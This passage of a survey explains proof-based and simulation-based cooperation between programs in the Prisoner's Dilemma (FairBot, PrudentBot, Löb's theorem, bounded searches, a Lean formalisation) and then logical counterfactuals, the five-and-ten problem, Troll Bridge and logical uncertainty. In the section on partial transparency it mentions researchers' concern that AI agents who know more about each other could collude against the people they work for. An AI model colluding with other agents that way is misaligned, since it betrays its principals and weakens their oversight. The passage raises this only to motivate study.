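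The proof works even if the two programs have different source code. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B, from the two programs' code.
2. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

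FairBot avoids the regress because it searches for any valid proof that its opponent cooperates, rather than running the opponent. The argument above is such a proof once we write out the proof of Löb's theorem in full.

Two FairBots cooperate because each searches for a proof that the other cooperates. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses this design. It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same four lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two CupodBots defect against each other, though a programmer might have expected CupodBot to be more cooperative than FairBot.

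Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything that some suitable weaker system proves. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot whose system is PA plus the false axiom □⊥ still cooperates with a FairBot whose system is PA plus the true axiom ¬□⊥, so mutual cooperation doesn't require a sound system. But a FairBot does need a sound system to be protected from exploitation. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1 always defects, yet the false axiom implies that it cooperates, so the FairBot with that axiom cooperates and gets 0.

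### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue that this is a flaw, and that it appeals to us only because we imagine CooperateBot as a trusting person. Many things behave like CooperateBot without having any interests that we care about. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, but which nobody would repay by infecting their friends.

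PrudentBot tests whether the opponent's cooperation depends on anything. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with X if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason that FairBot is. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3. FairBot and PrudentBot itself both pass, and PrudentBot cooperates with each of them.

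The second condition must use a stronger system than PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in PA, so it cannot prove that FairBot defects. PA+1 can, because PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates would make PA inconsistent. If both conditions used PA, PrudentBot would defect against a copy of itself.

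Barasz and colleagues show that a simpler agent, which decides by provability but considers only how the opponent acts towards it, cannot achieve the same behaviour. If PA proves that such an agent X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA proves the same of CooperateBot, so X must treat the two opponents alike.

### Computing outcomes with provability logic

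FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of modal agents. A modal agent's choice depends only on which statements about the opponent's choices are provable, where those choices are against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. The logic GL describes exactly this kind of dependence. Its axioms are the tautologies of propositional logic and all formulas of these two forms:

□(p → q) → (□p → □q)

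□(□p → p) → □p

GL has two rules of inference: from p and p → q, infer q; and from p, infer □p. Internal necessitation, □p → □□p, can be derived in GL, so it isn't needed as an axiom. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL's theorems are exactly the modal formulas that PA proves whatever arithmetical sentences we substitute for the letters.

We can compute what two modal agents do by using GL instead of finding proofs. The method uses a chain of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sentence □p is true at a world if p is true at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has nothing below it, so every sentence of the form □p is true there, including □⊥. World 0 represents a fictional situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2, which adds the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom, is not.

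A modal agent's definition mentions the opponent's choices only inside a □, so its choice at each world depends only on what happens at lower worlds. We can therefore work out the choices one world at a time, starting at world 0. They stop changing after finitely many worlds, and the final ones are what the agents actually do, assuming PA is sound. The chain also shows how strong a system we need to prove the outcome. PA proves a statement about the agents if it holds at every world, and PA+n proves it if it holds at every world from n upwards.

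When FairBot plays against FairBot, both cooperate at world 0 because every □ sentence is true there. At world 1, each checks whether the other cooperates at world 0. It does, so both cooperate again, and the same happens at every later world. Against DefectBot, FairBot also cooperates at world 0, but it defects from world 1 onward because DefectBot defects at world 0.

When the opponent is FairBot, PrudentBot's second condition holds at every world, because FairBot defects against DefectBot from world 1 upwards and PA+1 therefore proves that it does. The first condition works as it does between two FairBots. When the opponent is CooperateBot, the first condition always holds. The second requires PA+1 to prove the false statement that CooperateBot defects, so it holds only at worlds 0 and 1, where PA+1 is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot at worlds 0 and 1 and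 defects from world 2 upwards.

In the table, C stands for "cooperates" and D for "defects", and the first-named program comes first.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | 2, 2 |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | 1, 1 |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | 3, 0 |

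Since the method is mechanical, two members of Barasz's group wrote a program that used it to check their results.

PrudentBot does well against the agents in the table, but no modal agent does best against every opponent. For example, TrollBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which does not cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues doubted that anyone would meet a TrollBot by chance.

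Other opponents cause trouble without being perverse. Consider a cautious FairBot that cooperates only if PA is consistent and PA proves that its opponent cooperates. At world 0 it defects while an ordinary FairBot cooperates. At world 1 the ordinary FairBot defects because the cautious one defected at world 0, and the cautious one cooperates because the ordinary one cooperated there. From world 2 upwards both defect. Two ordinary FairBots would have cooperated, but adding the consistency condition to one of them prevents this, even though the condition seems harmless and is true if PA is sound. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of such cautious agents, and state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot can achieve mutual cooperation with only finitely many of them.

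### Searches of limited length

A program that can run in practice must stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch's FairBot_k searches all proofs of up to k characters and defects unless one shows that the opponent cooperates. Two copies of FairBot_k defect against each other if k is too small for any useful proof, but Critch proved that they cooperate once k is large enough.

The notation □_k φ means "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and p(k) is a statement about the number k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem states that if a system proves, for all k, that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The search limit f(k) must grow fast enough, and f(k) = k is enough for FairBot_k. The theorem requires a system that can describe any computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols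 and introduce abbreviations. It also assumes a bound on how much longer a proof becomes when the system verifies it formally.

The proof of the theorem follows the unbounded one, using a sentence ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)". The system proves ψ(k) for all large k in a single general proof of some fixed length N. A proof of ψ(k) for one particular k only adds a few lines that contain the number k. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, which takes 333 binary digits, the resulting proof has roughly 2N + 333 characters, far below the limit of 10¹⁰⁰. So ψ(k) has a short proof, and p(k) follows.

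Critch extended the result to programs that are not copies of each other. An agent is fair if it cooperates whenever a proof of its opponent's cooperation exists within its search limit. This limit grows with the length of the opponent's code to leave room for proofs about long programs. Any two fair agents cooperate once both limits are large enough, even if the limits differ.

The theorem establishes that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, which is the subject of problem MAIS-01 in Levine's *Math for AI safety*: given a proof of □P → P that takes k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of P need? In the usual proof of Löb's theorem, the long step comes near the end, when the system has to prove that it has a proof of ψ. That proof of ψ contains the whole k-symbol proof of □P → P, so the length of this step depends on how efficiently the system can verify its own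 proofs.

Levine also asks for an explicit threshold for two copies of FairBot_k in some specific system. The first task is to show, within that system, that the search limits grow as Critch's theorem requires. Critch's proof uses inequalities between these limits inside the formal system, so they must be provable there as well as true. Levine would then apply what the problem statement calls the "repaired" cooperation argument, though it does not specify the repair. As a first experiment, Levine suggests implementing the search in a weak system for two particular agents and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

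The size of the threshold matters because exhaustive search takes so much computation. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 symbols. A faster search that sometimes misses proofs may not be a substitute, because the argument for cooperation relies on the program finding a proof and cooperating whenever one exists. Barasz and colleagues had already warned that the computations might be intractably long.

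### Running the opponent instead

Another family of programs runs the opponent's code instead of searching for proofs. To prevent the infinite loop, the program sometimes acts without running anything. For example, suppose it cooperates outright with probability 0.1, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations that contains ten program runs on average and ends when a run cooperates outright. Every run above that one copies its choice, so both programs cooperate with certainty.

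Against DefectBot, this program cooperates 10% of the time, so it gets 0.9 on average instead of 1. DefectBot averages 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, nobody gains by switching to another program as long as the probability of cooperating outright is below one half. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists this kind of program, along with FairBot and PrudentBot, as programs that reach mutual cooperation in equilibrium with their own kind.

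In 2025, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer characterised the equilibria that simulation can achieve. Levine reports that advocates consider simulation more robust than Löbian cooperation and easier to understand. It needs no formal system or large search limit, and we can see why it works by following the chain of runs. However, it carries a small risk of exploitation and requires running the opponent, which might take a very long time.

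Programs that use the two approaches can also cooperate with each other. Suppose FairBot meets the simulating program. If PA proves that the simulating program is certain to cooperate, then FairBot cooperates, and the simulating program, which copies FairBot, is certain to cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the simulating program is certain to cooperate, so both programs cooperate.

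### A symmetry argument and a corrected example

Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell published a list of open problems about such games in 2022. Their name for the version of FairBot with a limited search was DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". One of the open problems was what happens when DupocBot plays against CupodBot with the same search limit.

The chain of worlds answers this quickly for unlimited searches. At world 0, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. At world 1, DupocBot defects because CupodBot defected at world 0, and CupodBot cooperates because DupocBot cooperated there. The outcome is the same at every later world. But this calculation relies on PA being unable to prove that an unlimited search has failed. A limited search is finite, so a system can prove that the search failed, and whether that proof fits within the limit is a delicate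 question.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Colomban Duclaux and colleagues avoid this question with a symmetry argument. Their proof system is PA with two extra constants, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and swapping the two constants throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

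CupodBot is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout its code, including in the statement it tries to prove. Because of this symmetry, when the two programs play each other, either both proof searches succeed or both fail, so the programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every search limit, not just large ones.

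The argument depends on a formal system designed to treat the two actions alike. Duclaux and colleagues had to devise a way of naming programs inside sentences so that swapping the constants for the two actions in a program's name gives the name of the program with those actions swapped. They claim the result only for their own system. In a system that always writes "cooperate" as 1 and "defect" as 0, swapping the actions in a proof could change its length by a few symbols, and the argument would not work as it stands.

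They also found an error in one of the 2022 examples. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, which never defects. But the implication is automatically true if DIMCID does not cooperate. So if there is a proof that DIMCID defects, there is also a proof of the implication, and DIMCID finds it and defects. By Löb's theorem, it follows that DIMCID defects. This argument does not depend on the opponent, so with a large enough search limit DIMCID defects against every program.

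### Checking the results by computer

Duclaux and colleagues formalised all of this in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a small, trusted program called the kernel can check. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements. Because the kernel checks each proof, readers do not have to trust the models, although they still have to trust an existing library of formal logic and ten definitions that fix what the theorems mean.

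About 96,000 of those lines prove the polynomial bound that replaces Critch's assumption about the cost of verifying a proof within the system. The polynomial has degree 16, which is good enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k. But even with every constant set to 1, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k passes about 2¹⁰⁸, or 3 × 10³². This threshold comes from an upper bound on the cost, so cooperation may begin at much smaller limits. Still, the proof is far from giving a practical answer to MAIS-01.

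Duclaux and colleagues name A. M. Berns's *ModalAgents* (2026) as the closest earlier work. It formalises the agents of Barasz and colleagues in Lean, but with unlimited searches, so questions about proof length do not arise.

Those questions remain open for some matches. Duclaux and colleagues considered 12 programs, which form 78 pairs counting each program paired with itself, and determined the outcome for 69. In the other nine, one program would have to prove, within its own limit, that another search with the same limit fails.

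Such a proof cannot always exist. A program could search up to its limit for a proof that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect if it doesn't. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, which would make the proven statement false. So it finds no proof and defects. It is then true that the program defects, but there is no proof of this within the limit.

Duclaux and colleagues connect the nine undecided pairs to an open problem about consistency. For each number n, the system can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof of this statement has at least nᵉ symbols for some fixed e greater than 0. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. If any of the programs in the nine pairs finds the proof it needs, about n symbols are enough. The Lean theorems for these pairs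 therefore state two outcomes, one for each possibility.

This uncertainty also affects PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues defined a version that uses the same limit for both of its searches. It still defects against CooperateBot, but it cooperates with DupocBot or with its own copy only if short enough proofs of failed searches exist.

Barasz and colleagues had expected their theorems to hold for limited searches "with the right parameters". For PrudentBot, that probably means a much larger limit for the test against DefectBot. A complete list of the steps in a failed search is a proof that it failed, and a large enough limit would allow a proof of that length. The larger limit would then do what PA+1 does in the unlimited version.

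### When programs know only part of the story

In practice, one program rarely has another's full code. An AI model might be able to query another without seeing its internals. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied partial transparency. They were concerned that AI agents that know more about each other may find it easier to cooperate against the people they work for.

In the experiments, each program receives a list of probabilities for which program it is facing. It adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if their identity were certain, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, called its caution. The library has eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that run their opponents against simple test programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1.

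Transparency, t, measures how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the opponent's identity, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). When t is below 1, a program may mistake its opponent for a similar one. The researchers measured similarity by behaviour, counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and by syntax, comparing the structure of their code. For 101 values of t and nine values of α, they calculated all the equilibria, including those in which players choose programs at random. They also simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those with above-average payoffs become more common.

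With full transparency, there are three kinds of equilibrium. Both players cooperate with certainty in one, with probability 11/18 in another, and never in the third. All 1,000 simulated populations started from random mixtures of the eight programs and ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot, usually survived alongside it. But DefectBot could invade a population of CooperateBots alone, while no program in the library can do better than DupocBot in a population of DupocBots.

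With less transparency, full cooperation appears abruptly. At α = 0.8 with behavioural signals, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, and every simulated population reaches it. More cautious programs need more transparency, as these thresholds show:

| Caution α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
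| Behavioural signals | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Syntactic signals | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Below the threshold, populations settle on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, where they keep cycling among four programs.

These results assume that the undecided searches fail. If they succeed, 959 of the 1,000 populations still reach full cooperation under full transparency, and the rest remain at mutual defection for as long as the simulation runs. Under partial transparency, high values of t still lead to full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution there is no longer a single threshold, because cooperative equilibria also exist in some ranges of low transparency, separate from the high values. The exact thresholds also depend on a library of eight hand-written programs, so they are weak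 evidence of where a threshold would lie for other agents.

A more general theorem in the same work does not depend on the library. Suppose each player can always swap their program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Then transparency does not change which outcomes are possible when each player settles on a single program, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. Transparency can therefore change these outcomes only if it reveals how a program will act in the game itself. For example, testing a program on sample inputs can support cooperation only if the program cannot distinguish those inputs from the real game.

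## Choosing an action by proving what would follow

FairBot and PrudentBot each look for one or two particular proofs, which a programmer chose for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A more general agent could look for proofs about what each available action leads to in any situation, then choose the action with the best result. Researchers developed such agents as a precise version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

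The agent A is a program that outputs an action. The universe U is a program that contains A's code and outputs a utility, a number that measures how well things turn out for the agent. The agent has the code of both programs. For each action a, it searches for a PA proof of a statement of the form A = a → U = u, meaning "if A outputs a, then U outputs u". It then takes the action with the highest u.

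Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) applies this method to Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. A second box contains $1,000,000 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The program U runs the agent A once to fill the boxes and again to see what A takes. From U's code alone, PA proves that taking only the second box gives $1,000,000 and that taking both gives $1,000, so the agent takes only the second. Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, recommends taking both because the choice cannot affect what the boxes already contain, and an agent that follows it gets $1,000.

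Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a proof-based agent does not need to be told where its copies are. If U contains a disguised copy of A, A can recognise it through a proof about U.

### The five-and-ten problem

In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. A deterministic agent takes just one action, so every conditional that assumes it takes a different one is true. If A leaves a $10 bill on the table, then "if A takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true, and so is "if A takes the ten, it gets a million dollars". These vacuous truths are harmless as long as the agent can't prove them. But the agent can reason about its own code, and once PA proves that A does not take an action, PA also proves every conditional that assumes A takes it.

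Suppose the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and U outputs the amount it takes. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", with x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise. Since the $10 is worth more, we would expect the search to fail.

Let φ be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

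1. Suppose PA proves φ. Given enough time, the agent's search succeeds, so the agent takes the five.
2. U outputs the amount taken, so U = 5. The first half of φ is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of φ is vacuously true.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning from the code of A and U, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ.

The agent therefore finds a proof of φ and takes the five. PA has proved nothing false. The second half of φ is true because the agent takes the five, and the agent takes the five because it has a proof of φ. Researchers call such a proof of φ a spurious proof. Giving the agent more time to think does not help.

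This agent has a built-in bias, since it takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default. It could instead search for any proofs about its actions, shortest first, and take the better action. In this simple case it takes the ten, because U's code gives very short proofs of what each bill is worth. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) explains why this is fragile. Suppose U runs a long computation before it pays out the $10. The genuine proof about the ten then has to cover that computation, but the spurious proof may be shorter because it relies only on the agent not taking the ten and can skip the computation.

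Slepnev also constructed an agent that gets its proofs from a separate program and checks each one before acting. If that program searches only for a proof that the worse action is best, Löb's theorem guarantees that it finds one. The proof passes the check and the agent takes the worse action, so an agent cannot safely act on every valid proof it receives.

### Playing chicken with the universe

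Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov's repair adds a step before the search. For each action, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take that action. If so, it takes the action immediately. They called this "playing chicken with the universe", and others now call it the chicken rule.

If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it cannot rule out any of the agent's actions, the rule never takes effect, and the vacuous conditionals are no longer provable. PA also cannot prove two different utilities for the same action, since together they would imply that the agent does not take it. In the five-and-ten problem, the only utilities PA can prove are 5 for taking the five and 10 for taking the ten, so the agent takes the ten. The same argument shows that the agent takes only the second box in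 Newcomb's problem.

The repair requires a sound system, not just a consistent one. Suppose the agent uses PA plus the false axiom □⊥. This system is consistent, but it proves that it proves everything, including that the agent will not take the ten. If the agent checks the ten first, the system therefore proves that the chicken rule makes the agent take the ten, and so that the agent will not take the five. When the agent actually runs, it finds no proof that it will not take the ten, but it does find a proof that it will not take the five, so the chicken rule makes it take the five.

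The repair also assumes a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells the agent whether any given statement has a proof. It further assumes that PA proves what utility each action would yield. If the agent finds no such proof for some action, it gives up, and Slepnev calls the universe "unfair". This often happens in games between agents that are not copies of each other.

Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) calls the rule unsatisfying because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and might delete the rule if it could. But the paper proves that one simple class of agents needs something like it. These agents have the oracle, and for each action they test the possible utilities in an order they know, recording the first one that PA proves. Suppose an agent tests 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five. If PA proved that the agent leaves the ten,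 the agent would record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and would leave the ten. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent leaves the ten.

Benson-Tilsen showed that starting with the highest possible utility for every action is the only strategy that guarantees the best action whatever the true utilities are. With this strategy, a proof that the agent will not take some action would make that action look as good as possible, which has the same effect as the chicken rule.

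Soares and Fallenstein's version of the agent also tests the best outcomes first. This procedure works when the agent evaluates its own choice, but can fail when we use it to evaluate another program. Suppose a program always outputs Low, and the payoffs for High, Medium and Low are 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program never outputs Medium, so it also proves that if the program outputs Medium, the payoff is 3. The procedure may therefore select Medium as the program's best option.

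### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents a problem by Sam Eisenstat in which agents that use the chicken rule still choose badly because of a different Löbian proof. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the first version means that PA is inconsistent. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge blows up and 0 for not crossing. Since PA is consistent, crossing is safe.

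In a simple version, the agent crosses if PA proves that crossing gives 10, and otherwise stays. This design already includes the chicken rule implicitly, because if PA proved that the agent stays, it would also prove that crossing gives 10, and the agent would cross. Let C be the statement that the agent crosses. The following argument takes place inside PA.

1. Suppose PA proves C → U = −10, and suppose that the agent crosses.
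2. The agent crosses only if PA proves C → U = 10, so PA proves that too.
3. These two conditionals contradict each other unless C is false, so PA proves ¬C.
4. The agent crossed because a certain proof exists. PA can verify that proof and read the agent's code, so PA also proves C.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
6. So if PA proves C → U = −10, then C → U = −10.
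7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C → U = −10.

The agent does not cross the bridge. The chain of worlds used for modal agents gives the same answer. At world 0, where PA is inconsistent and proves everything, the agent crosses and the bridge blows up. At every higher world it stays, in effect judging the crossing by what happens at world 0, the only world where it crosses.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. Demski does not object to the decision itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that PA is consistent.

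In a second version, the reasoning leads to a clear mistake. This agent assigns probabilities, giving probability 0 to anything that logic refutes. It takes any action with probability 0, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected utility, staying if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability 0. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing gives −10. Then staying has the higher expected utility, so the agent would cross only if crossing had probability 0, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent is therefore certain that crossing gives −10. It would stay even if an explosion cost only 0.000001 and a safe crossing gave 10, however unlikely it initially thought an explosion was.

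One reader replied that the agent's reasoning is sane and contains no error, because if the agent crosses, it must have proved itself consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that. Demski answers with an analogy from chess. A player who rejects a move because "I would have to be insane to play it" has not worked out what the move leads to, and the move might seem insane only because the player always avoids it.

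One could also reject the premise about the agent's code in step 2, because the proof depends on what the agent does by default when it finds no useful proof. Demski replies that we can adjust the troll to suit an agent with a different default. Another objection is that real agents don't respect every logical truth. Demski argues that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds, and that it will eventually find this one.

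The argument fails if the agent explores at random, sometimes crossing regardless of its calculations, because it then no longer crosses only for the reasons in the proof. The argument works again if the troll counts a random crossing as a dumb reason. According to Demski, an agent based on a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to unproved statements, might cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the Löbian proof. Demski omits the proof of this claim, so it is less secure than the two arguments above.

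An agent that learns only from rewards avoids the argument because it never draws conclusions from proofs. If it starts out expecting a good result, it crosses and keeps crossing. Giving up the chicken rule would also block the argument, but it would again allow the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common.

The remaining premise is that an agent should evaluate an action by assuming that it takes the action and seeing what follows. An agent using evidential decision theory does the same with probabilities, judging an action by how good the news of taking it would be. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes the theory's best-known difficulty, the smoking lesion. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer. An evidential agent would decide against smoking because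 smoking would be a sign of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, crossing is likewise a sign of inconsistency. Anyone who rejects this premise needs another way to say what would happen if the agent crossed.

### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

Such a claim is a logical counterfactual, since it concerns what would follow if a program gave an output that it provably does not give. In a shorter version of their paper, Soares and Fallenstein use the philosophers' term "counterpossible" for a counterfactual whose antecedent is impossible. On David Lewis's influential 1973 account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where its antecedent holds. If the antecedent holds in no possible world, the counterfactual is automatically true. Lewis's account therefore gives an agent no more guidance about an action it provably will not take than PA's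 conditionals do.

Some philosophers reject this consequence. Daniel Nolan argued in 1997 that some claims about what would follow from an impossibility are true and others false. His example was Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. It is true, on Nolan's view, that if Hobbes had succeeded, sick children in South America would not have cared. Nolan extended Lewis's method to impossible worlds. Timothy Williamson defends the older view that all such claims are true, and he argues that our sense of a difference is misleading.

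If Williamson is right, agents need something other than counterfactuals to compare their options. If Nolan is right, they still need to know which impossible world is relevant. When an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy, the relevant world should be one where the copy's choice changes too. In Troll Bridge, it should not be one where PA is inconsistent.

Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if a program output something other than what it actually outputs, and how that would affect other programs. An adequate theory would have to handle a copy of the agent written in another programming language, and an opponent that matches the agent's choice only 80% of the time. It should also cover programs that resemble the agent without referring to it. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that these questions have answers.

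One method uses a graph that shows which facts depend on the output of the agent's algorithm. To evaluate an action, we set that output to the action and trace the effects. This gives the right answer for identical copies of the agent, but nobody knows how to construct the graph from a detailed description of the world. A simpler method replaces the agent with a program that just outputs the action. Benson-Tilsen notes that this evaluates actions correctly if the universe responds only to what the agent does. But researchers studied proof-based agents to understand how an agent could recognise its own copies by deduction, and this substitution bypasses that reasoning.

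Another idea is to discard "if P then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q outright. When a reader suggested this in 2011, Slepnev replied that he could build a formal system that makes some proofs artificially long, which would bring back the Löbian trap. Eisenstat's problem was originally a counterexample to proposals based on proof length.

An agent can instead learn from experience. If it sometimes acts unpredictably, it gets evidence about actions it would normally avoid. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats this exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that use logical inductors. Demski and Garrabrant give an example where exploration misleads the agent. The agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. An unpredictable one-off theft might go unpunished, but a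 settled policy of stealing would keep it from being hired. Exploration gives the agent evidence only about the one-off theft, so it doesn't learn what the policy would lead to.

Uncertainty about hardware does not fix this either. An agent that almost always turns left might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect turning right to go badly, so it would always turn left.

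People seem to make such choices without a theory. Someone asked what would happen if they took the five might think "I'd have to be blind", but they still see that the ten is better. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something we do not yet understand.

Work in 2025 and 2026 does not appear to have settled the matter. The 2025 tiling results of Demski and colleagues address a separate question. The LessWrong wiki's entry *5-and-10*, last edited in March 2026, still introduces the problem as how to construct a theory of logical counterfactuals. Benson-Tilsen suggested that progress might come from a theory of logical uncertainty, as did Soares and Fallenstein. An agent that knows its own code but has not yet worked out its output can still treat each of its actions as possible.

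## Probabilities for unproved statements: the requirements and the first attempts

Nobody has computed the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π. The axioms of arithmetic determine it, and a short program would print it if it could run for long enough. Until then, someone betting on whether the digit is 7 should put the chance at about one in ten. This is logical uncertainty, in which the axioms settle a statement that the reasoner has neither proved nor refuted.

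In ordinary probability theory, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A reasoner who is certain of the axioms must therefore be certain of everything that follows from them, however long the proof. If a remote digit of π is 7, for example, the statement that it is 7 must have probability 1 even before anyone computes it. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. The statistician L. J. Savage pointed out in 1967 that, to comply with the theory, a person betting on such a digit would have to compute it first, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

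Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, imagine a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Probability theory can describe the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but not that of someone who knows exactly which machine it is and hasn't worked out where the ball will go. Soares and Fallenstein argue that almost all practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of the second kind, including any attempt to foresee the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a program.

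### Coherent assignments and Gaifman's condition

To make the problem precise, let P give every sentence in the language of PA a number from 0 to 1. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call P coherent if it meets two conditions:

- If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Other familiar laws follow, such as P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ). The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of complete theories, which are consistent extensions of PA that settle every sentence. P(φ) is the total weight of the theories that contain φ. For example, we could give half the weight to theories in which PA is consistent and half to theories in which it is not. But every theory in the mixture contains the same true statement about the 10³⁰th digit of π, because PA proves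 it. A coherent assignment can therefore give probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 only to sentences that PA cannot decide, so it describes what a reasoner might believe after thinking forever.

The mixture in this example gives probability one half to "some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1". Yet if PA is consistent, PA proves of each particular number that it does not code such a proof, so the statement that one of the numbers 0 to n does has probability 0, however large n is. Gaifman proposed a condition that rules this out. The probability of "some number has property ψ" must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers 0 to n has it, and the probability of "every number has property ψ" must be the limit of the probability that they all do.

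### Why no program can compute a coherent assignment

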